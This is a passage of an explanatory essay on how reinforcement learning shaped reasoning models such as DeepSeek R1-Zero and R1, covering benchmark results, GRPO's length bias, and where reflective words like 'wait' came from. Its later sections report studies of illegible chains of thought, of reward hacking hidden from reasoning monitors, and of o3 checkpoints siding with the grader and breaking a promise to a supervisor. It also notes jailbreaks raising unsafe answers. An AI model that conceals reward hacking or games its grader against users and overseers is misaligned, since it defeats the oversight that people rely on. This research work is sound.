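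These scores are now mainly of historical interest, because by December 2026 the best models had largely solved benchmarks of this kind. At the time, R1-Zero's scores were close to those of OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek-V3, which had the same base model but conventional fine-tuning and RL, scored 39.2% on the same test. V3 was a general assistant and had not gone through R1-Zero's long RL run on hard problems, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of worked examples.

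On MATH, an easier set of problems, R1-Zero improved most on the hardest level, from about 55% to 90%. The RL run took 512 GPUs a little over eight days and cost an estimated $202,000. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) puts the cost of the base model at about $6 million, so RL added roughly 3%.

R1-Zero's answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. The reward did not directly favour length, but longer reasoning left room to check a result or try another method. Guo and colleagues found that ten words associated with reconsidering, such as "mistake", "verify" and "however", became five to seven times as common during training. "Wait" was nearly absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more frequent after step 8,000.

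The longer answers came partly from a change in the training setup, although DeepSeek attributed them to the model's own adaptation. At step 8,200, the team doubled the maximum length of an answer to 65,536 tokens, and the paper reports that both length and accuracy then jumped. The surge in "wait" came at around the same time. Longer answers would contain more words like this even if the model spent no larger a share of its reasoning on checking.

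The best-known example comes from partway through training. R1-Zero was solving an equation with nested square roots and had squared both sides twice when it wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then started again from the original equation. DeepSeek called this an "aha moment" for the researchers too, because RL had produced a problem-solving method they had not taught.

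The printed excerpt is weak evidence for this. After the interruption, R1-Zero squares both sides again, and the excerpt ends before it reaches an answer. The model writes like someone who has had an insight, but the excerpt doesn't show that the restart helped. Other researchers soon questioned whether the behaviour was new, since the base model had learned from so much human text. The rise in accuracy is much stronger evidence that RL improved the model.

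### Mixed languages and narrow skills

DeepSeek found R1-Zero's reasoning hard to read. It sometimes switched between Chinese and English within a chain of thought, probably because the base model had learned mostly from those two languages. The accuracy reward was the same in either language or a mixture of both. As with the simulated drivers who ignored the right of way, the reward left out a convention that mattered to people. R1-Zero's final answers also gave only the result, with no summary of the reasoning.

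R1-Zero was good at the kinds of problem it had practised and poor at much else. It scored 46.6% on a test of following instructions, such as keeping to a required format. DeepSeek-V3 scored 86.1%, and even the base model scored 58.6%, so RL seems to have made the model worse at this. R1-Zero also did badly on writing tasks and on a test of editing code in several languages.

### Putting examples back: DeepSeek-R1

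DeepSeek made R1 for ordinary users, in four stages that alternated between examples and RL.

First, the team fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, most of it from R1-Zero. The researchers kept R1-Zero's correct and reasonably readable answers, and human annotators rewrote some of them in a more natural, conversational style. A language model then rewrote others in the same style, and people checked the results. R1 therefore learned to reason largely through RL and learned from people mainly how to present its reasoning.

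The second stage was reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, with a language-consistency reward equal to the share of words in the reasoning that are in the intended language. If the question is in English and 50 of the 500 words of reasoning are Chinese, this reward is 0.9. The algorithm adds it to the other rewards, so if two answers are both correct and in the same format, the one whose reasoning mixes languages less gets the higher advantage.

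In the third stage, the team used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 correct reasoning examples, leaving out those with mixed languages or long, hard-to-read paragraphs. The team then added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions and other tasks, and fine-tuned the original base model on the whole set.

The last stage combined RL on reasoning problems with learned reward models for helpfulness and safety. The team trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of answers that DeepSeek-V3 had ranked, so this measure of human preference came partly from a machine. To limit reward hacking, the team used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps.

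Scores changed as follows. Except for the Codeforces rating, the figures are percentages.

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 after first examples | After reasoning RL | After 800,000 examples | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Chinese high-school olympiad, 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
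| Programming contests (Codeforces rating) | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| Following instructions (IF-Eval) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| Writing and general requests (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

R1 gained much more in usefulness than in mathematics. Its AIME score was only 1.9 points higher than R1-Zero's, and it did worse on the Chinese olympiad and on graduate-level science. The comparison can't show whether human-preferred examples caused those two lower scores by limiting R1's reasoning, because R1 also differed from R1-Zero in its language reward, its general training and the length of its RL.

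The first stage, training on a few thousand examples, raised the base model's AIME score from about 15.6% to 59.0% before R1 had any RL of its own. R1's training then took about 41,000 GPU-hours, compared with 101,000 for R1-Zero. This fits the view that examples provide a head start, although R1-Zero had to be trained first to supply them.

DeepSeek tested the language reward separately on a model with 7 billion parameters. Without the reward, the model increasingly mixed languages as RL went on. With it, mixing stayed stable, while accuracy was about the same in mathematics and slightly lower in programming. The test doesn't show how much the reward affected R1's own accuracy, or whether it made the model's reasoning clearer in ways other than language. Unclear reasoning became a more serious problem in some later models.

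Guo and colleagues thought R1-Zero's raw reasoning might have potential beyond "the limitations of current human priors", but they chose readability for a product.

### Teaching smaller models

DeepSeek also compared RL with imitation on the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B from the Chinese company Alibaba. It trained one copy for more than 10,000 steps using RL without worked examples. It trained the other to imitate the 800,000 examples from R1's third stage, with no RL.

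| Training of Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 | Graduate-level science | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-RL | 47.0% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| Imitating R1's examples | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |

Imitation worked much better, but the examples came mostly from a much larger model that had itself learned through RL. Stockfish had similarly benefited from the games of Leela Chess Zero. DeepSeek did not include examples written by people in this comparison, so the result is little evidence of how well they would work. The team concluded that copying a stronger model is the economical way to improve a small one, but that progress beyond human ability may still need larger base models and more RL.

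### What peer review changed

*Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the paper in September 2025. According to Scientific American, the reviewers' comments led DeepSeek to describe the model in less human terms and to say more about its training data and safety.

The first preprint described developing reasoning "without any supervised data". The revised paper refers to "minimal reliance on human labeling efforts", which is more accurate because the model learned from human text and reference answers. The revision keeps the "aha moment" but warns that R1's lively, first-person reasoning could make users trust it too much. R1 uses "I" more often than R1-Zero, which tends to use "we" or avoid the first person. The paper attributes this style mainly to DeepSeek's design choices, not to human-like intelligence.

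The new safety tests included jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Without DeepSeek's external filter, the jailbreaks raised R1's share of unsafe answers from 25.2% to 85.9%.

The revision also addressed a suspicion, reported in the press in January 2025, that DeepSeek had trained R1 on the output of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek told the reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, but acknowledged that the web pages used in pretraining included many answers generated by OpenAI models. Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, who reviewed the paper, said that he couldn't be completely sure, but that replications by other laboratories suggested the method worked well enough without such copying.

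DeepSeek also ran its own experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, released in August 2024, before o1. After about 10,000 steps of zero-RL, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the conventionally fine-tuned version. The base model can't have learned from o1's answers, so zero-RL can improve reasoning without them. But Qwen2-Math was already specialised in mathematics before RL, which may be why it improved when DeepSeek's first model of that size had not.

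## How much of R1-Zero's reasoning came from human text

AlphaGo Zero started with random parameters, so it had to learn every good move from its own games. R1-Zero started as DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had already learned from trillions of tokens written mostly by people and partly by other companies' AI models. R1-Zero's reasoning could therefore have come from RL, pretraining or both.

RL could hardly have trained a language model from random parameters. If the model picked each token at random from a vocabulary of 100,000, its chance of writing a particular 20-token answer would be 1 in 10^100, so in practice it would never earn a reward to learn from. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that pretraining both helps and limits RL. It makes sensible answers common enough for RL to reward. But an answer very different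 from the model's usual output is usually nonsense and earns no reward, so RL has trouble finding ways of reasoning that pretraining did not supply.

There is strong evidence that RL made R1-Zero more accurate, weak evidence that its style of reasoning originated in RL, and mixed evidence on whether RL gave it new abilities. People often conflate these three claims.

### Higher accuracy, and how to measure it

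Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, tested DeepSeek-V3-Base and R1-Zero on the same 500 problems from the MATH dataset. R1-Zero solved most of the problems that the base model got wrong, which supports DeepSeek's own results.

The size of such a gain depends on the base model's starting score, which can be misleadingly low. Liu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model from Alibaba, on MATH-500, a standard test, with three different prompts. After RL, their version of the model scored 80.0%.

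| Prompt for the base model | Score before RL | Apparent gain from RL |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero's template | 0.0% | 80.0 points |
| Qwen's own template | 50.6% | 29.4 points |
| The question alone | 69.0% | 11.0 points |

"Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training" suggests that Alibaba may have pretrained Qwen2.5-Math on questions joined directly to their answers, which would make a bare question the most familiar format. An unfamiliar template hid much of the model's ability, so some of the improvement during RL was only a recovery of that ability. But RL also raised the model's AIME 2024 score to 43.3%, well above the 16.7% that the base model reached with the best prompt format tested. R1-Zero's own starting score is less likely to understate its base model's ability, because its template made DeepSeek-V3-Base more likely to answer the question.

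*Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points even when Rulin Shao and colleagues trained it with random rewards. The score rose by 29.1 points when the rewards depended on the right answer.

Random rewards favour no answer over any other. One proposed explanation for why their effects don't cancel out is the clip function in the RL objective. With ε at 0.2, it stops reinforcing a choice once its probability has risen by a fifth. A choice that starts at 1% reaches that limit at 1.2%, but one that starts at 90% never can, because its limit would be 108%. Random updates may therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to do, which in Qwen's case included reasoning in computer code.

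Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. When researchers showed it the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reconstructed the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points out that Alibaba acknowledged possible contamination in its own report on the model, because the training and test problems in MATH are so similar. A third group of researchers thinks the clipping effect is too small to matter and that the strength of the base model is more important, since they also found gains in models outside the Qwen family.

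Researchers haven't settled which explanation is right. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) adds evidence that the prompt matters too. In one experiment, a partly trained model received coin-toss rewards for its responses to strings of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the tokens came with an instruction to solve a maths problem. The instruction could bring out useful behaviour, which some of the random updates then reinforced.

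These experiments cast doubt on many claims about RL that rest on Qwen models and older tests, but they don't show that correct rewards are useless. The gains from random rewards largely vanished on AIME 2025, and Llama and OLMo-2 models improved little or got worse. On an uncontaminated test, only correct rewards produced stable gains.

Pretraining still strongly affects how much a model can gain from correct rewards. Liu and colleagues applied the same RL method to three versions of Llama-3.2-3B, a small base model that was poor at mathematics, and averaged each version's scores over five tests.

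| Pretraining | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.3% | 6.8% |
| Plus mathematical text | 6.0% | 14.8% |
| Plus mathematical text, then questions joined to answers | 0.1% | 20.7% |

The version with both kinds of extra text scored lowest before RL and highest afterwards. A base model's test score can therefore be a poor measure of what the model has learned from its text.

### Longer answers and the corrected GRPO

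DeepSeek presented R1-Zero's growing answers as a sign that it was learning to think for longer. Liu and colleagues argued that some of the growth could come from a flaw in GRPO. The algorithm divides each answer's advantage equally among its tokens, so that each token in answer i gets the weight:

GRPO: (r(i) − mean reward) / (standard deviation of rewards × number of tokens in answer i)

In the earlier example of eight answers, two of them correct, each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. If a wrong answer is 1,000 tokens long, each token gets −0.00058. If it is 4,000 tokens long, each gets only −0.00014. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. Among correct answers, short ones get more reinforcement per token.

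Dividing by the standard deviation also distorts the weights. If 8 of 16 answers are correct, the standard deviation is 0.5, and dividing by it doubles the weights. If only one is correct, it is 0.24, and the weights roughly quadruple. Very easy and very hard questions thus count for more than Liu and colleagues think they should. Their correction, Dr. GRPO (for "done right"), removes both divisions:

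Dr. GRPO: r(i) − mean reward

Every token in a wrong answer in the example now gets −0.25, however long the answer is. (A constant divisor, the same for all answers, keeps the updates to a reasonable size.)

In a test on Qwen2.5-1.5B, answers grew longer under both GRPO and Dr. GRPO while the reward was rising. Under GRPO they kept growing after the reward's rise had slowed, while Dr. GRPO prevented this and made wrong answers much shorter without reducing accuracy. Liu and colleagues also found a similar length bias in all five open-source PPO implementations they checked, so reproducing R1-Zero's growth in answer length with a different algorithm didn't rule out the bias as a cause.

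Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) got nearly the opposite result in *Ring-Zero*. They applied zero-RL to two base models from the Chinese company Ant Group, one with 104 billion parameters and one with a trillion. In tests on the smaller model, counting every token equally, as in Dr. GRPO, made answers grow quickly, while dividing by length kept their length steady. Answers also grew on easy questions that the model already solved on the first attempt. The two teams' methods differed in other ways, so the effect of the length term probably depends on the rest of the setup.

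Either way, growing answers are poor evidence that a model is learning to think more carefully. When Tang and colleagues doubled the maximum length of an answer from 16,000 tokens to 32,000, the answers became almost twice as long, but the reward barely improved. (R1-Zero's accuracy did rise when DeepSeek raised its limit.)

### Reflection before RL

Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3-Base, before any RL, already wrote passages similar to R1-Zero's "aha moment", which had suggested that RL taught the model to stop and reconsider. In one answer, the base model wrote "Aha! I can use this" after spotting a trigonometric identity. In another, about Pascal's triangle, it wrote "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again."

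R1-Zero reflected on its work more often than the base model did, but the reflection did not reliably help. Liu and colleagues sampled 100 of R1-Zero's answers to each question in a set and compared those that contained reflection with those that didn't. On nearly half the questions, the reflective answers were no more accurate. This comparison can't rule out a benefit during training, when trying a second approach might help the model find answers worth reinforcing.

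*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (Essential AI, 2025) studied when models become able to correct mistakes in reasoning. The researchers used OLMo-2, a family of open models whose developers publish versions from many stages of pretraining. They gave each version a solution containing a mistake, added the word "Wait," and checked whether it could still reach the right answer. Another AI model had planted the mistake in some tests, and in others the model being tested had made it.

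They tested 40 versions on six sets of problems, for a total of 240 combinations. The models recovered at least once from a planted mistake in 231 combinations and from one of their own in 154. A single recovery is weak evidence, but success with planted mistakes also rose steadily as pretraining went on. The models also recovered from some planted mistakes without the added "Wait," although in those cases they seldom mentioned the error.

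A base model may be able to reflect but rarely do so unprompted. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *From Emergence to Control*, found explicit reflection in only 0.6% of Qwen2.5-1.5B's answers to MATH-500. They then took solutions from a version of the model fine-tuned on R1's reasoning, cut each off just before the word "wait", and had the base model continue them. The base model reflected in 18.6% of cases, while the fine-tuned version did so in nearly all of them. In both models, internal activations also differed clearly depending on whether reflection followed.

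### Where "wait" came from

These studies show that reflection can exist before RL, but they don't show whether RL can also produce the words typical of reflection in a model that lacks them. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) traced the word "wait" through 120 models and training stages. They counted its uses per 1,000 tokens in answers to MATH-500 and considered it nearly absent if the rate was below 0.05.

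They examined 18 zero-RL runs that started from base models without the word. Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 points, but "wait" stayed nearly absent in 17 of the runs. Other phrases, such as "hmm" and "hold on", didn't take its place. One of the 17, Open-Reasoner-Zero, went from 10.8% to 91.4% while writing "wait" four times in about 2.4 million tokens. (Its base model scored low partly because of the prompt template, so RL's real contribution was probably smaller than 80 points.)

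| Model | Training | MATH-500 accuracy | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Zero-RL | 10.8% → 91.4% | 0 → under 0.01 |
| General-Reasoner-4B | Zero-RL | 71.2% → 79.0% | Under 0.01 → 0.29 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Imitating R1's reasoning | 35.8% → 89.5% | Under 0.01 → 3.25 |
| OLMo-3 7B | Mid-training | 0.1% → 35.7% | 0.04 → 4.03 |
| OLMo-3 7B | Zero-RL, after all pretraining | 52.3% → 84.9% | 5.07 → 12.68 |
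| MiMo-7B | Zero-RL | 65.8% → 76.4% | 4.95 → 6.62 |

General-Reasoner-4B was the exception among the 18. Its base model, Qwen3-4B, wrote the word once in 434,190 tokens, but after RL the model used it regularly, mostly to correct itself. Kou and colleagues suspect that the habit was latent, because Alibaba had increased the share of reasoning and synthetic data late in pretraining. They couldn't confirm this, so this may be a real case of RL making a very rare word common.

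Training on written reasoning introduced the word "wait" much more reliably. Of 14 models that lacked it before being trained to imitate reasoning traces, 13 used it afterward. In OLMo-3, it was almost absent after the main stage of pretraining and became common during mid-training, when the developers added reasoning traces to the data. Such traces often come from other AI models, so a model that writes "wait" may not have learned it directly from people.

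RL could multiply a base model's use of "wait" if the model already used the word, as it did in OLMo-3's and MiMo's published zero-RL recipes. But when Kou and colleagues trained the same OLMo-3 base for 400 steps using GRPO without a KL penalty, the word's rate fell slightly. They also found that RL can remove the word entirely. They fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 512 correct solutions with sentences that began with "Wait", which raised the word's rate to 7.52 per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of RL, it did not appear once in about 3 million tokens, while accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%. Nearly half the fine-tuned model's answers had been running into a length limit, which created an incentive to cut words, but "wait" also virtually disappeared in a second run with a much higher limit.

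RL also changed how OLMo-3 used the word "wait". Kou and colleagues gave the model partial solutions, some with an arithmetic error inserted. The model wrote "wait" soon after 47.1% of the errors before RL, and soon after 73.7% of them after RL. Its rate of false alarms in error-free solutions rose less, from 19.9% to 25.4%. So RL made the model better at marking errors, as well as more likely to write "wait" in general.

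R1-Zero probably belongs with OLMo-3 and MiMo, since its base model could already write "wait" before RL made the word more common. But Kou and colleagues studied RL only on models with up to 32 billion parameters, and R1-Zero has 671 billion. They also tracked words, and a model can check its work without using those words. They do give good evidence that RL can greatly improve accuracy without producing this style, and that the style usually comes from earlier training data.

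Other parts of a model's style may have a similar origin. Tang and colleagues' trillion-parameter model used the term "brain fart" for its own mistakes and sometimes wrote that it would "wing it". No reward targeted these phrases, and the researchers suspect they came from internet forums in the pretraining data.

### Did RL create new ability?

To find out whether RL lets a model solve problems that its base model can't, researchers often use pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose there are only two problems and RL changes a model's success rates like this:

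| | Problem A | Problem B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5% | 2% | 3.5% | 99.7% |
| After RL | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

With one attempt, the RL model does far better. With 256 attempts, the base model almost always solves both problems, while the RL model never solves B. RL made the model more reliable on A, but the model lost a solution to B that the base model could occasionally find.

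In practice, researchers sample n answers to a problem, count the c correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random selection of k answers includes at least one of them:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If one of four answers is correct, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 50%.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and image-based problems. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and tested it on 821 competition problems it hadn't trained on.

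| RL steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

They concluded that RL made the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find, but didn't add new ones. On AIME 2024, another RL-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B solved 19 problems at least once, and the base model solved all of those and four more. The base model also assigned high probability to the RL model's written solutions. But a model trained to imitate R1's reasoning did better than its base at every k, so it had gained new solutions from R1.

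A model with enough attempts can get the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore removed problems that the model could guess without reasoning and read its solutions to the hardest remaining problems. The base model had solved seven of these, and for five it had written at least one valid solution. They found the same trend in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test, so luck doesn't explain the result.

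A more serious limitation is that the models were fairly small and their training was short. Yue and colleagues left open whether a model trained with much more RL would eventually overtake its base model, and sampling 32 answers per question instead of 8 during training did improve the RL model's results at high k. In the ProRL project, a team at Nvidia trained a small model for much longer and reported that it could then solve problems that its starting model had failed at every attempt. But the starting model had already learned from R1's reasoning, so ProRL was not zero-RL. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that RL can take a model beyond its base.

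Tang and colleagues' results support parts of both views. Early in the trillion-parameter model's training, its pass@1024 rose, meaning it solved problems that the base model had missed in 1,024 attempts. Tang and colleagues call this stage "discovery". In the next stage, "sharpening", pass@1024 levelled off while pass@1 kept climbing. But the base model may already have been able to produce even the "discovered" solutions, though rarely. If it solves a problem once in 100,000 attempts, it has only about a 1% chance of solving it in 1,024. Tang and colleagues also write that pretraining sets a "rigid upper bound" on what RL can achieve. Their curves are consistent with this but don't establish it, since they didn't vary the pretraining data.

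The dispute is partly about what counts as a new ability. AlphaGo's model of human play gave move 37 a probability of one in 10,000, so 50,000 samples from that model in the same position would almost certainly have included it. By the standard of pass@50,000, RL and search added nothing, even though no human professional had considered the move a good one until AlphaGo played it.

Greater reliability can also make longer tasks possible, as with StarCraft strategies that need many correct choices in a row. Suppose a base model can do every step of a ten-step proof, but gets each one right only 10% of the time. Its chance of completing the proof is one in 10 billion. If RL raises its success rate on each step to 90%, that chance rises to 35%.

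## What reinforcement learning did to models' written reasoning and motives, 2025 and 2026

R1-Zero mixed Chinese and English in its reasoning, which DeepSeek reduced in R1 with readable examples and a reward for keeping to one language. Other models trained by RL have since written stranger things. According to a comment on *The unintelligibility is ours*, a post on the forum LessWrong, OpenAI's o3 learned to write phrases like "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions" in its chain of thought.

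Developers read chains of thought to find mistakes and catch models cheating. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) point out in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* that other models increasingly read them too, either to monitor the model that wrote them or to learn from it.

### Why rewarding answers doesn't keep reasoning readable

Suppose a model answers question q by writing a chain of thought c and then an answer a. If the reward r depends only on the answer, the model's expected reward is:

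J = sum over c of π(c|q) × sum over a of π(a|q,c) × r(a)

If a chain of thought in plain English and one in a private shorthand both lead to the right answer 80% of the time, they have the same expected reward, J, so the reward does not favor English.

*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Koller, 2026) proves that RL with verifiable rewards allows a model's language to drift without limit, while supervised fine-tuning does not. In supervised fine-tuning, the loss for a piece of text is the negative natural logarithm of its probability. If the probability of a readable phrase in the training examples falls from 50% to 1%, its loss rises from 0.69 to 4.6, and training pushes the probability back up.

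The proof shows that drift is possible, but not what starts it. One possible cause is chance. RL reinforces everything in a successful answer, so a strange word that happens to appear in several correct answers becomes more common. Another is that the strange wording may help the model solve the task. In Koller's experiments, drift occurred specifically when RL taught the model new reasoning tasks, for which nobody could get the required behaviour from the base model. On familiar tasks, RL can simply make the base model's human-like solutions more common.

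A KL penalty can keep a model's wording close to the base model's. Suppose the base model prefers a readable wording to a strange one by 99 to 1, but the strange one raises the chance of a correct answer from 50% to 60%. Under the formula for piKL in Diplomacy, the best policy multiplies the odds of the strange wording by exp(0.1/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.1, the model uses the strange wording about 3% of the time and gains little of the extra accuracy. With β at 0.01, which is still a stronger penalty than R1-Zero's, it uses the strange wording more than 99% of the time.

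Koller also proves that limiting drift limits the expected reward, and concludes that at the frontier, developers can't make reasoning easier to monitor without harming performance. That harm can be small, though. In this example, if the strange wording has no advantage, the KL penalty preserves the 99-to-1 preference without reducing the reward. DeepSeek's language reward also reduced accuracy only slightly in its test on a small model.

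### How common illegible reasoning is

Most of the evidence about o3 comes from excerpts that Schoen and colleagues published in 2025 in a study of training against scheming. The person who commented on "disclaim disclaim" suggested that o3's writing changed slowly because nothing rewarded it for keeping a human style. Another participant in the discussion compared the reasoning a model writes after capability training, but before safety training, to their own hard-to-read notes. Both comments are informal impressions, and excerpts chosen for their strangeness can't show how much of o3's reasoning was written this way.

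*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* compared 14 models. R1, R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters into their reasoning, then gave coherent final answers. Anthropic's Claude models were noticeably more legible. So training a model to reason doesn't inevitably make its reasoning illegible, though the comparison can't show which part of Claude's training made the difference.

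R1's result may also be partly due to the company that ran the model. R1's parameters are public, so many companies host it. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* repeated the study's test of R1 on graduate-level science questions, using the same code but a different host. The average illegibility score fell from 4.30 to 2.30. No answer scored above 5, whereas 29.4% had scored above 7 in the original study. Both hosts seem to have stored the model's parameters at the same reduced precision, so precision probably doesn't explain the difference. A commenter on *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* also reported trouble reproducing the original result.

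A fault in the first host's setup could have produced much of the gibberish. But the new test covered only R1, and DeepSeek itself had reported that R1-Zero mixed languages. R1-Zero's problem has recurred in other models, but the evidence doesn't support a general trend towards unreadable reasoning.

### Whether the unreadable parts help

Strange passages in a model's reasoning could be a useful notation that people don't know, or they could be useless text that RL happened to reinforce. The 14-model study tested this by making a model answer from only the legible parts of its reasoning, and accuracy fell by about half. But when the researchers sampled many responses to the same question, the less legible ones were no more likely to be correct.

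The first result suggests that the strange parts matter, but cutting them also leaves the model with text unlike what it normally writes, which could lower accuracy by itself. The second result is evidence against the idea that the strange text is a superior notation. So is the repeated test of R1, in which the model was more legible and much more accurate, although a faulty host could have caused both the gibberish and the wrong answers in the original test.

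Some researchers suspect that RL might favour extra words regardless of their meaning. A language model runs its whole network once for each token, so even a meaningless word gives it more computation before it answers. This would explain why o3 repeated "disclaim", which is hard to see as an efficient way to express an idea.

### Readable reasoning can still mislead

A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. A readable one can still leave out what mattered. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small experimental run in which a penalty accidentally applied to the model's reasoning. Terms associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent, but the share of hacks the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without that penalty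 on its reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start.

Excluding the reasoning from the reward doesn't completely solve this. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* found that training a model only on how safe its final output looks can also make its reasoning look safer than it is. A model that learns to write safe-looking outputs can start to write its reasoning the same way. Safe-looking reasoning also makes a safe-looking output more likely, so RL reinforces the two together. The researchers proposed two changes to training that reduced the problem.

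OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* treats models' limited control over their reasoning as reassuring, because a model that can't easily shape what it writes is less able to mislead a reader. The degree of control varies between models, and Cheng reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had more than any current model on a benchmark created after Gemini's release.

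### Models that side with the grader

RL may also change what a model aims at. A model that finishes a programming task might be trying to do what the user wants, or whatever it expects the grader, the program that scores its work, to reward. Both aims usually lead to the same behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated them in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what models believed about the grader.

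They fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. For one copy, the documents described a grader that prefers double quotation marks in code and users who prefer single ones. For the other, the preferences were the other way round. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks. If R₁ and R₂ are the shares of answers in which the two copies use mostly double quotes, the gap is:

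gap = ln(R₁ / (1 − R₁)) − ln(R₂ / (1 − R₂))

A positive gap means the model favors the grader's preference. The researchers needed the parties' preferences to conflict because, in early tests that described only one party's preference, models inferred that everyone else wanted the same thing.

Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. In most tests, it correctly identified whom the model had been trained to please, though the model trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader in three of four tests.

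They then applied it to four checkpoints (versions saved at different stages) from an RL run of o3 without safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided more with the grader when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. When the conflict didn't involve the grader, how much the checkpoints favored one side changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that later checkpoints had simply become better at absorbing documents.

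In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish its task only by breaking the promise. In the new documents, honesty conflicted with finishing the task.

| o3 checkpoint | Broke promise when grader rewards finishing and leadership wants honesty | Broke promise when grader rewards honesty and leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
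| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

Switching the grader's preference from honesty to finishing the task roughly doubled the early checkpoint's odds of breaking the promise and multiplied the late checkpoint's odds by nearly 70. The late checkpoint had already been breaking the promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so most of the change came from teaching it that the grader rewards honesty. Its honesty in that condition was therefore fragile, since it depended on the belief that the grader would reward it. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed a similar pattern.

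In a March 2026 post for OpenAI, Schoen and Nitishinskaya reported that reasoning about graders had increased during the same o3 run. Højmark and colleagues also cite an Anthropic finding that connects motives with faithfulness. In about 5% of sampled RL episodes, a monitor reading Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned one.

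The o3 result comes from a single training run, mostly on short programming tasks. The increase was clear on two of the four main coding tests and mixed on the other two. Fine-tuning on the documents could also have changed the models in ways the researchers didn't intend.

On December 4, 2026, the pseudonymous vigji reported in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* that the same method did not produce the effect in versions of Olmo 3 from before and after RL. The result is a reason for caution about generalising from o3. However, Højmark and colleagues had needed many attempts to make their documents work, and they caution that a null result on a new model might only mean that the documents failed.

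The kind of reward seems to matter as well as the amount of RL. Højmark and colleagues tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on programming tasks that rewarded cheating on the tests. On one measure of coding style, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points in the Chinese model Kimi K2.5.

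The test measures whose preferences a model's behaviour follows, but not why it follows them. It can't distinguish a model that values reward for its own sake from one that uses reward to protect some other goal. In an interview summarised in The Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, Schoen doubted that current models are secretly pursuing long-term plans and thought that they mostly seek reward. But he warned that a model with a real long-term goal could behave the same way.

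### Why varied training could favour reward-seeking

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a simple rule for how quickly RL with GRPO spreads a behaviour. In each batch of training, the behaviour gains:

change in log-weight = κη × π × A

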